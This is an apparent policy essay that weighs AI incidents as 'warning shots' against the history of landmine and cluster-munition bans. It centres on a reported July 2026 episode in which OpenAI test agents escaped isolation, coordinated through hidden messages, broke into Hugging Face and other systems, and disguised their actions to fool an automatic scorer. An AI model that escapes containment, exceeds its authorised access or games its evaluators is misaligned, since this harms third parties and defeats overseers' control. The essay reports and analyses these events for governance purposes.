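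The oldest objection to treating AI incidents as warning shots is that they are ambiguous. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, made hostile remarks to some users. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern concluded from the reaction that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible has happened yet, so some people can see a warning where others see a minor bug that engineers can patch.

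*Will there be warning shots?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, objects that an AI able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that leave people time to stop it. Any disaster that people survive would therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and observers could reasonably conclude that the weaker system was the whole problem.

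Sceptics may also be hard to persuade. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which they were asked how they would react to incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than 10 billion dollars of damage. Their estimate of the risk rose from 0.10 percent to only 0.25 percent. They were predicting their own reactions, though, and might respond differently after living through such a disaster.

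*Strategic Preemption* argues that a warning shot may not slow a race between developers even if it convinces all of them of the danger. In a simplified version of the argument, the first company to deploy a powerful system gains V if the system is safe, the second company gains S, and both lose D if the system causes a disaster, which happens with probability p.

- Going first is worth (1 − p)V − pD.
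- Coming second is worth (1 − p)S − pD.

The advantage of going first is the difference, (1 − p)(V − S), which does not depend on D. An incident that convinces both companies that D is larger therefore does not change their reason to hurry. But if one company thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, a larger D gives it more reason to hurry, because it does not want the rival to make the first attempt.

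In the paper's model, a warning shot works only if it is severe enough to bring in outside rules, such as liability for developers. A treaty would be such a rule, so the model does not show that warning shots are useless. It suggests that they have to change what governments do, because alarming companies would not be enough.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 11 and 12 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. (An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps.) According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran mostly on a research model that the company did not intend to release, with weaker safeguards than its public products. OpenAI had meant to cut the agents off from the internet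 and from each other, but failed at both.

The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. They also got into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they reached other outside systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products, and the intrusion injured nobody.

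Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company linked it to the breach the next day. It notified Hugging Face and announced its role on 21 July, and later updated its statement to name outside investigators (OpenAI 2026). In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had already seen agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what those messages meant.

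OpenAI investigated with the security company CrowdStrike and published a 37-page report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, published a 91-page analysis the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the first signs in May and most of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. OpenAI was far more open than the Israeli army was about its cluster strikes in Lebanon, but in both cases the organisation under investigation set the terms.

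One of the three, Ajeya Cotra of METR, gave a personal account of the findings in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Cotra counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other, of which 700 worked together on the attack. Axios reported "thousands" of agents in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The figure of 70,000 messages reported in the press covers both messages and files, and the raw data held some 1.2 million entries, mostly file fragments. If campaigners quote the largest number without its unit, they will repeat the mistake made with the figure of 110 million mines.

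Interpretations of the incident also changed as evidence came out. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and cited a Hugging Face employee's impression that the agent had behaved fairly cautiously. In reasoning that OpenAI published a month later, an agent noted that the attack on Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised. Cotra had expected to find that the agents were stealing answers to their test, but they already had a way to get the answers. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automatic scorer so that they could fool it.

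OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Cotra called it a major warning shot and possibly the last, since later agents might hide their activity better and companies might conceal it. She also judged it to be more than halfway from the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier to an AI takeover. Nobody has a scale for measuring that distance, so her estimate is best read as a sign of how alarmed a well-informed investigator was.

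Other companies had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions a disclosure by Meta. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that OpenAI's agents had intruded into an Australian government portal and several American government websites. These cases make it harder to dismiss the July intrusion as one company's mistake.

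### What followed, and what was already moving

Most of the steps that governments and companies took in 2026 were voluntary, and some came before the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Force |
|---|---|---|
| By 2 June | Trump signs an order on government review of new AI models | Voluntary for companies |
| June | The US government puts export controls on two Anthropic models | Compulsory, until the company strengthened security |
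| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | The company's own decision |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models | The company's own decision |
| 25 September | The United States and China agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel | An agreement to talk |
| 29 September | Trump and six technology executives sign an accord | Voluntary |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi discuss human control of military AI | Nothing in writing |

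The June order shows how cautious the American government was before the intrusion. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump cancelled a signing event in May because he thought an earlier version might make the country lose its lead over China, and then signed a revised one without ceremony. The only compulsory step in the table also came in June, when the government in effect took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market and worked with the company on their security before allowing them back (Fortune, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). In August the White House would not publish the framework for its reviews. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Illinois signed an AI audit law before anyone disclosed the intrusion.

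OpenAI's own measures are the easiest to connect to the incident, because the company says it quarantined the research model and delayed major training runs in response. But it attributes its stricter safeguards both to the intrusion and to the abilities of Astra, the model it was about to release. The August pause covered training to prepare models for public use, and the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

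The reasons for the September pause are less clear. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) linked it to intrusions during the summer, while the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced it to another escape on 20 September. Either way, OpenAI was reacting to its own agents and could resume when it was satisfied with its safeguards. That makes the pauses less binding than Norway's moratorium on cluster munitions, which a government imposed on its armed forces.

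The accord of 29 September is one page long. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* lists its four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check them, outside auditors, and an independent board committee. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it with the president of OpenAI. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text allows that governments could later make its measures law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

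Voluntary pledges also had a precedent. Fifteen companies made commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, seven in July and eight in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as a bridge to government action. Three years later, after a series of intrusions, a different administration obtained another set of pledges from fewer companies. The incidents may well have made outside audits more prominent in the accord, but the audits remained voluntary.

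The dialogue between the United States and China has the best chance of developing further. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it would meet by November. Before leaving for Shenzhen that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover ways of testing advanced models and a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Veja reported on 19 November that the two sides had not yet settled the channel's details. It also noted that the intrusions by OpenAI's agents had raised concern about AI that acts without supervision, though no official account attributes the agreement to them.

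At the summit, Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States would not permit "globalist" regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent told an interviewer that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The reported agreement also has little to do with the intrusion, which involved no weapons. Biden and Xi had reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024.

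In November, US Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development in response to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who doubted that people could keep control of a vastly more capable system. The Republicans had just lost seats in the midterm elections, and a change in Congress could affect AI law more than the intrusion did, much as the 1997 election affected British mine policy more than Diana did. Birkland's two-year limit for detecting an event's effects runs until July 2028, so it is too early to conclude the incident failed to produce binding rules.

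### Who keeps the records

Campaigners against landmines could eventually draw on hospital files, household surveys and the Landmine Monitor. Several organisations now keep lists of AI incidents, but these lists depend heavily on press reports. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) used the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which recorded about 20 incidents a month in 2018 and many more by October 2024. People were using far more AI by then and journalists were writing far more about it, so the rise alone does not show that AI had become more dangerous.

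*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows how press-based records can mislead. After the robotaxi company Cruise had to suspend its service in October 2023, Department of Motor Vehicles records show its collisions falling almost to zero. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors build largely from news reports, shows a rise over the same period because the suspension attracted so much coverage. The paper also tested 17 events, including fatal crashes and new regulations, and found that none was followed by a statistically significant change in reported incidents over six months.

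These databases also suggest that ordinary incidents seldom change the rules. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found that law or policy changed after 79 of roughly 1,060 incidents (7.45 percent). This figure overstates the effect on governments because it includes companies' internal policies. One of the 79 was TikTok's decision to publish its privacy policy in Dutch. The AI system itself was changed after 112 incidents, and companies initiated 109 of those changes.

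Deciding which incidents to count is also hard. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined the 48 incidents in the AI Incident Database to which a responsible organisation had publicly replied. These had 638 reports between them, about 13 each, so they were probably among the best-publicised cases. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested proposed criteria on ten incidents and excluded the Israeli army's reported use of AI to identify targets, because military uses were outside its scope. It also excluded a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting, on the grounds that the AI could have detected the danger but did not cause it. Surgeons counting mine injuries had similar trouble when patients did not know what had injured them, but they did not have to decide whether a mine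 was only part of the cause.

The best remedy would be a duty to report incidents. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach within about a day of establishing it, so such a rule would have changed little in July, but it might have changed a great deal in May if it had required the team that saw the first messages to report them.

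METR wants investigators to have much more access than it had in August. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Only the developer can grant most of this access. The ICRC needed a government's permission to work in a war zone, but it could examine wounds without asking the weapon's manufacturer.

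### Comparing the conditions

The conditions that helped the two weapons bans were only partly in place for AI in 2026.

| Condition | Mines and cluster munitions | AI after the July 2026 intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Countable victims | Thousands of hospital patients; 192 civilians in Lebanon over 17 months | A few organisations, nobody injured |
| Clear attribution | Wounds typical of buried mines; submunitions of known types | OpenAI identified its own agents four days after the victim's disclosure |
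| Independent records | ICRC hospitals, the UN centre in Tyre, later the Monitor | METR and Redwood, at OpenAI's invitation |
| A rule already drafted | Campaigners' demand for a complete ban; a sponsors' text before Oslo | Proposals for reporting, audits or a halt, but no agreed treaty text |
| National restraint | Belgium's laws, Norway's moratorium | Voluntary American measures, the Illinois law, companies' pauses |
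| Willing states | Canada in 1996, Norway in 2006 | Many possible members, but few with leading developers |

The lack of injured people is less of an obstacle than it appears, since the number of victims did not explain the response to Lebanon either. But the duds there were in gardens and on a hospital roof, where a photographer could record them. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* makes a similar observation about cyberattacks. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline did not reach the pipeline's control systems, but it led to petrol queues in the United States and White House involvement. An attack on Ukraine's grid in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours and got little attention outside the security community. The Hugging Face intrusion disrupted ordinary life even less than the Ukraine attack.

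Attribution was better than sceptics had feared, because OpenAI had the logs and admitted responsibility. A criminal group running a freely available model would have no reason to do the same.

The closest parallel to the July intrusion is the M85 bomblet, because duds in Lebanon discredited its test results. The intrusion likewise discredited OpenAI's assumption that its isolated test environments would contain its agents. Axios concluded that AI companies can no longer guarantee such containment. The parallel is incomplete because the M85 failed with its safety device fitted, whereas OpenAI was running its agents with reduced safeguards. The company can still argue that better protection would have worked, and nobody outside it has shown otherwise.

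Willing campaigners also matter, and harm does not automatically produce them. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter (2011) asked why campaigners had taken up mines and blinding lasers but not depleted uranium or autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Carpenter concluded that a few well-connected organisations, such as the most influential charities and international bodies, largely decide which issues a network of campaigners adopts. Campaigners already knew about autonomous weapons, since Carpenter cites a 2008 *New Scientist* headline about anti-landmine campaigners turning their attention to war robots. Human Rights Watch and other groups did not launch a campaign against autonomous weapons until 2013.

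Carpenter's argument is about which causes campaigners adopt, and governments can still reject those causes. For AI, it suggests that a similar campaign would depend on whether organisations with contacts in many foreign ministries take up the issue of runaway agents. METR and Redwood, which are technical research groups, supplied the evidence, much as the ICRC's surgeons did in 1991.

Blinding lasers are also the best precedent for acting before a disaster. In 1994 the ICRC was campaigning with a brochure that compared lasers with the poison gas of 1918. Governments banned blinding laser weapons the following year, before armies had used them widely and without needing a casualty count. But no army depended on the weapon, so governments gave up very little by banning it.

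### Where the analogy fails

Mines injured people one at a time for decades, so evidence could accumulate while governments hesitated. Errors in the early figures mattered little because mines kept injuring people and better surveys followed. If the harm people fear most from AI is an irreversible loss of control, there may be no series of cases to count. Smaller incidents could still provide some evidence, but only about the systems that caused them.

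That evidence may also become less reliable as the danger grows. Cotra's team found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts it studied, agents had disguised what they were doing to fool the automatic scorer. The examples were fairly obvious, and the team found no successful attempt to edit the record afterwards. A more capable system might hide its actions better, a problem that researchers counting mine casualties did not face, although the counting was difficult for other reasons.

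Campaigners could question the military value of mines, but nobody can plausibly argue that AI has little value. Trump called it "almost completely good" in Shenzhen, and even people who want strict limits usually expect large benefits from it. A treaty would more likely have to restrict particular systems, tests or uses than ban AI outright. It would need definitions like those that took up much of the Dublin negotiations on cluster munitions, but for a technology that changes far faster.

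An AI treaty without the largest powers would also achieve much less than the weapons bans did. Canada and Norway pursued those bans without the United States, Russia and China, but each member could still give up its own weapons and destroy its stocks. The companies that develop the most advanced AI are mostly American or Chinese. A treaty among other states could limit what those companies sell in its member states, or require reports about intrusions there, but it could not stop a training run in California or Hangzhou. The game-theory argument also applies, because a government that believes it is in a race may see a warning as a reason to develop the technology first.

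The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 may be a better model for responding to AI incidents than the weapons bans. Within five months, governments adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. Fallout had crossed many borders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, with the Soviet Union as a member. The conventions did not stop anyone from building reactors. A promise between the United States and China to report serious AI incidents to each other would be similarly modest and would suit a danger that neither country can contain alone.

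AI has no equivalent agency, and the two governments would have to trust each other's reports. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that fatal mistakes with military AI will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", and argued for working out the dangerous scenarios beforehand. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, with disputes over chips and export controls still unresolved.
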